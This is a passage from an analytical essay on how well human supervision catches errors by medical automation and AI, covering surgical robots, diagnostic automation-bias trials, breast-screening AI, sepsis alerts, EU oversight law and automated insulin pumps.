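To guard against some of these faults, the da Vinci measures the position of each joint with two sensors and stops automatically when the readings differ by more than a set amount. Boeing added a similar check to MCAS after the crashes. Stopping is fairly safe in an operating room, because the surgeon can usually finish without the robot or postpone the operation. In 536 reports, the robot signalled a system error. Teams switched to another technique in 330 of these and rescheduled in 133. Of these 536 reports, one involved a death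 and 23 involved injuries.

Surgeons can also respond badly after the robot stops. In one case, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down with an error it couldn't recover from. The surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of converting to a conventional operation. The procedure took a very long time, the carbon dioxide that gave the instruments room to work leaked away, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame poor training in handling such faults.

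### Newer analyses, and data that could settle the cause

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same scale with later reports. A July 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls it the most comprehensive source on adverse events. Newer studies cover parts of the database. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. The reports describe 546 events, 56% of which were hardware failures during the operation.

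*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023 to train software that sorts them. A patient was harmed in 2,084 of the reports, or 46%, compared with about 14% in Alemzadeh's study. The researchers assembled the reports as training data, not as a complete count, so the higher share doesn't mean that the robot became more dangerous. In their example of a harmful event, the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died.

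A randomised trial can separate the effects of the robot from those of the surgery if someone also judges the cause of each adverse event. *Safety and accuracy of robot-assisted pedicle screw fixation* reports such a trial for screws placed in the spine. Adverse events occurred in 11 of 32 patients in the robot group and 10 of 34 in the control group, and the researchers judged that the robotic procedure caused none of them. But the trial is far too small to measure the risk of death. By the 3/N rule used for Waymo, finding no harm from the robot in 32 patients is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as about 9%.

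Recordings would be a more practical way to study rare deaths than trials. If hospitals logged both the surgeon's hand movements and the instruments' movements, investigators could see whether an instrument had moved without a command. With the robot's internal sensor readings, they could often tell a software error from a broken part. They would also need video of the operation, an independent finding on the cause of death and the total number of procedures. The MAUDE reports rarely include anything close to this, though Alemzadeh and colleagues recommend better logging.

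### A navigation system before and after the addition of AI

Software can contribute to an injury without moving an instrument. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system.

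TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Reuters does not mention any deaths.

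Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them. According to one suit, the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. The two patients had the same surgeon, which makes it harder to separate the device's effects from those of his practice.

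The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Reuters does not say how many operations surgeons performed with each version of TruDi, so this increase does not show whether operations became more dangerous. If the use of TruDi also grew ninefold, the rate of reports per operation did not change. People may also have become more willing to report problems. In Alemzadeh's study, the annual number of reports on surgical robots rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013 while procedures rose tenfold, yet deaths and injuries per procedure hardly changed after 2007. Publicity about the robots and a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices probably explain part of the rise in reports.

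There is also some doubt about whether the AI was involved. Acclarent said its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most reports allege errors in locating the instruments, which may be a separate function. A wrongly labelled artery could mislead a surgeon just as badly, but the reports don't establish which part of the system failed, if any did.

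If the allegations are true, keeping a human in the loop can fail because the human can't tell when the machine is wrong. TruDi cannot cut anything, and the surgeon makes every movement, but a surgeon working near an artery he can't see has little independent evidence to check the display against. In one of the lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery.

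Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 devices with AI. Only about 115 of these mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The total includes non-surgical devices, such as heart monitors, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company or regulator has to conclude that something is wrong with the product. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, of which 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients before they go on sale, so some faults will first appear in use. The FDA may also have become less able to spot them, since about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main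 unit for assessing such devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

### Robots that operate without a surgeon's commands

A few research robots do make their own decisions during surgery. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that performed part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs, clipping and cutting the structures that connect the gallbladder to the body.

The system learned by imitation from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, with captions describing each task. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), one program plans the tasks and another generates the robot's movements. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it, for example by telling it to move its left arm slightly, and that it learns from the correction. A supervisor could therefore fix a small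 error without taking over the instruments.

The researchers tested the robot on eight sets of gallbladders and livers that differed from one another, Medical Brief reports. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who led the work, told Science Friday that the robot completed all eight procedures in a row without human intervention. It sometimes made mistakes, such as missing with a clip, and corrected them itself. In 30 earlier training sessions, researchers sometimes had to correct it, according to Courthouse News.

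Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, far below what a patient would accept. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not separate the gallbladder from the liver. Some years earlier, Krieger's team had a robot operate autonomously on a live pig, but only with specially marked tissue and much more preparation. Nobody had to intervene in the eight tests, so they don't show how well a surgeon would catch the robot's errors.

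Other experiments have been less successful. In *ProCut* (2026), a robot cut real tissue along a path that a person had drawn on a camera image. It succeeded in five of ten trials and recovered from a deviation in two more. It failed in the other three, twice because the software misinterpreted the image and once because it misjudged the shape of the cut. These were decision errors, and a surgeon looking at the same image might have noticed at least the misinterpretations.

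In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a surgical robot's software attempted to remove the appendix from four live rabbits under a surgeon's supervision and completed the operation in three. The surgeon placed the instruments, told the software which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any moment. The software controlled an electrically heated cutting tool and issued commands five times a second. If the surgeon needed one second to recognise an error and react, the software would issue about five more commands in that time, which could be very dangerous near an artery.

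No such system seems to have been trialled on human patients yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, published in January 2026, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in people. In September 2026, *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* still described autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research. Bone-milling robots and eye lasers have treated people for years, but they carry out a sequence that the surgeon has already set or approved. In a human trial of a robot that chooses its own movements, researchers could analyse the surgeon's takeovers, as Waymo analysed those of its safety drivers, to produce the first measured catch rate for surgery.

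## Doctors checking the work of diagnostic AI

Several teams have measured how often doctors catch the errors of diagnostic software, though nobody has yet done the same for surgeons supervising autonomous robots. The researchers plant wrong answers among cases whose right answers they know, and count how many the doctors accept. The software only makes suggestions, so the doctor is in the loop in the strict sense. Doctors reading a scan also have more time than the drivers and pilots in the earlier cases, who sometimes had only seconds.

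Even so, doctors in these experiments accepted many of the wrong answers, sometimes more than half. Trials with more accurate software, including one with over 100,000 women in Sweden, have had more favourable results.

### Radiologists who received false ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors assess breast images and decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

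| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggested rating that was too high. Such an error tends to cause unnecessary tests rather than a missed cancer.

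The radiologists also rated about a fifth of the images wrongly when the suggestion was right. These cases belong in h, the harm that supervision causes, because the software alone would have given the correct rating. The software was right on 70% of the last 40 images. If the rates in the table apply to those images, the very experienced radiologists were right on about 71% of them and the inexperienced ones on about 62%, so the inexperienced ones would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced ones would have done worse than the software alone if it had been wrong on fewer than about 28% of the images. But a BI-RADS rating is not a diagnosis, and a rating that differs from the reference doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

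*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were not using a real product. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep software that was wrong 30% of the time. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one.

### Cancers that the software missed

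In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening programme to examine 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms unaided, and six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas.

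The program missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone, but 39% when using the program. An estimate based on their unaided work would therefore have been nearly twice their actual detection rate with the program. The earlier experiment on electronic prescribing showed the same pattern.

Eye-tracking showed that, on the cancers the program missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This is a small change for such a large loss, so some readers may have noticed the tumour but dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

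The readers sometimes disagreed with the program. In another 14 cases it marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the program, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the program marked three areas, with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the program, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

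The researchers recommend that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But the median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

This was a small pilot study, and the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the program would be wrong in almost half of them. The readers also saw every case twice, although any memory of the first round would probably have helped them in the second.

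Other studies differ on how much protection experience gives. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of the brain's arteries. When the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers judged it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Experience generally seems to help, but the aneurysm study is too small to show that it removes the problem.

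### Whether explanations expose a biased model

Software could show doctors how it reached an answer, so they could reject bad reasoning. FDA guidance asks developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI for two cases, a standard model for three and a deliberately biased model for three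 more. About half also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each model moved that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased models by about two points, but the margin of error runs from nearly three points worse to seven points better, so they may have made no difference.

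One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age that have nothing to do with pneumonia, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to realize that a highlighted bone meant the model was estimating the patient's age. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

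A biased model lowered accuracy by two to four times as much as a standard model raised it. On these figures, software with heatmaps would still raise average accuracy if fewer than about a third of its answers were biased. However, the average would not show which patients were harmed. If the model were biased about patients over 80, its errors would repeatedly affect them in every hospital that used the software.

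### Wrong advice from language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in writing, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according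 to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors, so the difference on those three was presumably about twice as large.

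Training clearly didn't make the physicians immune. The trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

There is better evidence that warnings help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases alongside recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, as well as an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

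The case ratings came from three other language models, so the improvement depended on machines flagging the errors for the physicians. That resembles Bainbridge's advice to give operators an automatic alarm. But these errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because researchers, not ChatGPT, wrote them. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, models trained on similar texts could make the same one. The signal would then stay green, which might leave the physician worse off than having no signal.

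Citations can mislead physicians in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. They tested it on 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could change their own answers.

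In 48 instances, a physician had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did.

A careful supervisor should check the sources, and doing so usually worked, because CORA was right far more often when a source supported its answer. The check failed when a source only seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign the appearance of support at random, so these questions may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference.

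### When doctor and machine together do worse than the machine

The table below shows all the gains and losses from supervision in the CORA study. Chanda and colleagues don't publish this table, but it follows from their counts.

| CORA's answer | Number | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

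The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA, but CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. As supervisors, they caught 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and rejected 67 of its correct answers. In most of those 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

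The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI tended to lower its performance. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks that required a decision and more favourable results in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Diagnosis is mostly a decision task, so it belongs to the group with losses.

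Later trials with language models mostly agree. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

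*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two further randomised trials. In one, physicians who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those who did not, but they took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming an opinion, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone.

A larger trial suggests that the shortfall is avoidable. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for patients whose doctors had sought a specialist's opinion. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they were still worse than those of leading models alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that the model had made. They also had good ideas that the model lacked, and Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted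 recommendations to the physicians' plans would have made them better than the model's. On average, physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it.

Lee's argument that people and machines make different mistakes therefore holds up fairly well in medicine, but combining their answers is difficult. If doctors must approve everything, they make the final decision even on questions where the machine is usually right, and they can't easily tell which questions those are.

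None of these trials compared patients' survival. They used written cases and scoring rubrics, and a model can do well on those without being able to examine a patient or notice that the history in the record is wrong. The version of CORA using Llama 4 was right only 62% of the time on open-ended questions about recently published cases, which the underlying models could not have seen in training. This score is hard to compare with the others because the question format changed, but doctors might well do better than the model on such cases.

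### What happens when the software is rarely wrong

Experimenters plant many errors because real ones are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a real AI system, so the errors were the system's own. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%.

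Pathologists worsened their diagnosis by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of the 120 observations where the AI was wrong. They didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have been wrong on their own in some of those cases. Still, following bad advice did harm in only 0.2% of all observations, and diagnoses improved with AI more often than they got worse.

Total harm can fall when a machine makes fewer errors, even if people catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare, as the vigilance research suggests. A patient is better off with a machine that errs 2% of the time and a mediocre supervisor than with one that errs 30% of the time and a good supervisor.

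### Breast screening in Sweden

The best test of this in real patients is MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University.

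*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main safety result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group, according to HealthDay (2026). Screening found 73.8% of cancers in the control group and significantly more in the AI group. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, epocrates reports.

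ecancer describes the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A gap of 11 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 40% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The researchers designed the trial to find out whether AI-supported screening was unacceptably worse than double reading, and it wasn't. Whether it is better at preventing interval cancers remains uncertain, although ecancer also reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years.

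Rough arithmetic shows how this result can be compatible with the British experiment, in which readers overlooked cancers that the software had missed, despite the apparent conflict. The control group's figures imply about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose the software misses one in ten of these, or 0.67 per 1,000. If automation bias lowers the radiologists' chance of finding them from 71% to 39%, about 0.21 more cancers per 1,000 women go undetected. The software can make up for this by helping radiologists find 4% more of the other six cancers.

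MASAI shows that software can take over part of a second reader's work without an evident loss of safety. The reduced workload also matters because breast radiologists are in short supply. The trial had no group whose mammograms were read by software alone, so it doesn't show what the radiologists added. It also doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, whose claim compares people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone.

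The trial has not shown that AI-supported screening saves lives. It measured harm by interval cancers instead of deaths because researchers can count interval cancers within two years. They are a reasonable substitute, since they are cancers that screening failed to find early, but many women who have one survive. The number of cancers detected is even less informative, because some grow so slowly that they would never have killed anyone, and finding more of them would raise the detection rate without preventing a death.

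### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) counted deaths in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, which examined a sepsis warning system called TREWS at five American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. TREWS monitored patients' records and alerted clinicians when it detected signs of sepsis. A clinician then had to evaluate the patient, confirm or dismiss the alert, and order treatment.

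The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die in hospital, a relative reduction of about 19%. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it saved one life for every 30 patients.

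That is a big assumption, because nobody assigned the response times at random. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients with clear symptoms who were easier to treat, or on wards with more staff. The adjustment accounts for differences in the records but not for everything a nurse sees at the bedside. The comparison is also between fast and slow responses to the same software, so it doesn't measure the effect of having the software.

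The human's role here differs from that of a radiologist checking for false ratings. The software had already found the sepsis in these patients, and the danger was that nobody would act on a correct alert soon enough. Deaths from such a delay count towards h. This doesn't mean the software should order antibiotics by itself, since it also raises false alarms and the study did not test this.

### Severe harm in AI advice, and why it is not a count of deaths

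*First, do NOHARM* also gives the best current estimate of how often AI medical advice could cause severe harm. Wu and colleagues took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants in which physicians had changed some details. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Specialists rated how much each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how severe the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it.

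The team compared these ratings with the advice of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A supervising doctor can check and approve every recommendation on a list without noticing that something is missing.

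Other estimates fall within the same range. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. A patient who asks a chatbot directly may have no professional checking the answer, in which case catching an error depends on what the patient knows.

It is tempting to multiply such a percentage by the number of consultations and call the result a death toll. Several things have to go wrong before an error on a test case becomes a death:

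deaths = n × s × u × m × k

Here n is the number of consultations, s is the share in which the advice could cause severe harm, and u is the share of those in which no one corrects the advice. m is the share of uncorrected errors that cause severe harm, and k is the share of those harms that are fatal. NOHARM measures only s.

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 10% of a million consultations. If half of these errors go uncorrected, a tenth of the uncorrected errors cause severe harm, and a tenth of those harms are fatal, 500 people die. If each of these three fractions is a third as large, about 19 die. Nobody has measured the three fractions for AI advice in ordinary practice, so forecasters could choose values that seem reasonable and get very different totals.

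Patients can be harmed without AI too. Wu and colleagues found that recommending no action could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any AI system they tested. Even a mediocre model could therefore help a patient who would otherwise get no specialist advice. Doctors also make diagnostic errors, and according to one estimate cited in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, such errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. AI could cause many of these deaths and disabilities and still reduce the total.

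Lee's figure of hundreds of thousands of deaths is easy to imagine in medicine, because there are so many patients and the human error rate is high. But the available studies don't provide a death toll, and they don't support the idea that requiring a doctor's approval would prevent every death.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has made human oversight of medical AI a legal duty. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26,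 a hospital using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The new date for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, including medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

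The Act does not set a minimum catch rate or require developers to measure one with planted errors. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard by comparison.

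## Insulin pumps and defibrillators that act without a clinician

Automated insulin pumps treat patients with no clinician present, because no doctor could approve a dose every five minutes, day and night, whereas a radiologist can check a mammogram before anyone acts on it. Automated external defibrillators also work without a clinician, deciding whether to shock someone whose heart has stopped pumping. Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a clinician.

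### How an automated pump chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which in severe cases leads to seizures, coma or death. Too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

An automated system has three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A program estimates where the glucose level is heading and how much insulin from earlier doses is still active, and a pump then delivers insulin through a thin tube. The simplest version of the calculation is

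dose = (G − T) / s − i

where G is the glucose reading, T is the target, s is how far one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose, and i is the insulin still active. With a reading of 230 mg/dL, a target of 110, a sensitivity of 40 and one unit still active, the dose is two units. If the sensor wrongly read 70, the formula would give minus two. A pump can't take insulin back, so it would stop delivery while the patient needed two more units. Real systems use forecasts and spread their corrections over time, but a false reading misleads them in the same way.

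Because only food or medicine can undo an overdose, manufacturers limit how much insulin the program may give, and the program cuts delivery when it predicts low blood sugar. If the pump loses the sensor signal, it typically returns to a preset rate. Alarms warn the patient of high or low blood sugar and of some blockages.

The patient is still on the loop, though asleep for about a third of the time. Patients have to enter their meals into most systems, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. They also replace the sensor and tube, eat sugar when their glucose is low, and should prick a finger to test their blood when a reading doesn't match how they feel.

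### Trials against patients who set their own doses

Automated insulin pumps control glucose better than injections on average. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a trial of 252 people aged 2 to 80. Among those with poor control at the start, automation lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among the others, it cut the share of time spent with low glucose by 4.8 percentage points.

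Emergencies are much harder to compare because they are rare. The automated group had 1.82 cases of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years, but this is only about one event among 129 people followed for six months. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* and *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas in Patients*, which pooled several trials, give the ratios below. The iLet is an automated insulin system. A ratio above one means more events with automation, and the brackets show the margin of error.

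| Trials pooled | Severe low blood sugar | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated systems in children and adolescents | 1.70 (0.63 to 4.60) | 2.24 (1.13 to 4.42) |
| The iLet against standard care | 2.22 (0.83 to 5.94) | 2.42 (0.11 to 51.33) |

All four ratios are above one, but only the ratio for ketoacidosis in children has a margin of error that excludes one. That result is based on eight cases, seven of them in the automated groups. If the groups had been equal in size, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the published margin of error looks too narrow.

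The program may not have been responsible for those cases. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found that researchers consistently attributed ketoacidosis to a failed infusion set, the tube and needle that carry the insulin, or to patients not using the device as instructed. An earlier trial, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, had one case, also from a failed infusion set. This is a mechanical failure rather than a decision error. It is dangerous because pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies to fall back on. A patient who notices the rising glucose can replace the infusion set and inject insulin by hand, so supervision has a good chance of working if the patient is awake.

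Patients who set their own doses also have emergencies. *Declining Frequency of Acute Complications Associated with Tubeless Insulin Pump Use* followed 1,311 patients in a German and Austrian registry who switched to a pump without automation. Before the switch, 6.3% had at least one episode of ketoacidosis and 5.5% had low blood sugar severe enough to need help. After three years with the pump, these figures were 2.2% and 4.1%. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since people are more likely to change treatment after a bad year. But the results suggest that wearing a pump does not necessarily increase ketoacidosis.

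*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found fewer cases of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis among people using an automated pump in ordinary life than in historical data. The study had no control group, and some of the researchers worked for Tandem, which makes the pump.

None of this evidence measures deaths. By the 3/N rule, even a trial in which 800 people used automated pumps and none died would be consistent with a true risk as high as about one death per 270 people during the trial. Better glucose control probably saves lives in the long run, but the number of lives saved is inferred from glucose readings.

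### The glucose sensors that read falsely low

In November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving falsely low glucose readings. *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the warning covered about three million sensors in the United States and that Abbott blamed a manufacturing problem. By 14 November the company had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA. All seven deaths occurred outside the United States.

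Injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026, with no further deaths, according to FOX 4 News' *FDA*. The American Hospital Association's notice *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* says that the FDA put the recall in its most serious class and told patients to throw the affected sensors away. As with the surgical robot reports, "associated with" doesn't establish that the fault caused each death.

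The available evidence suggests that people acted on the false readings, but it doesn't establish this for each death. The FDA describes the danger as wrong treatment decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin, and its alert doesn't mention pumps. Some automated pumps can use these sensors, so a pump could have been involved in some of the seven deaths, but nobody has published an account that would show whether one was.

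If patients made the decisions, these deaths don't count towards Lee's toll, because the sensor only displayed a number. They also show that a person who trusts a false low reading can do more harm than a pump, because the pump can only withhold insulin, while the person may skip insulin and also eat sugar. But a person, unlike a pump, can do a finger-prick test, which would have exposed the error.

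Most recalls of the pumps themselves, including the two below, have concerned problems other than a working pump calculating the wrong dose. In 2020 the FDA announced a recall of Medtronic pumps because a broken ring could make them deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic knew of 2,175 injuries and one death. In 2024 Tandem recalled a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA listed 224 injuries and no deaths.

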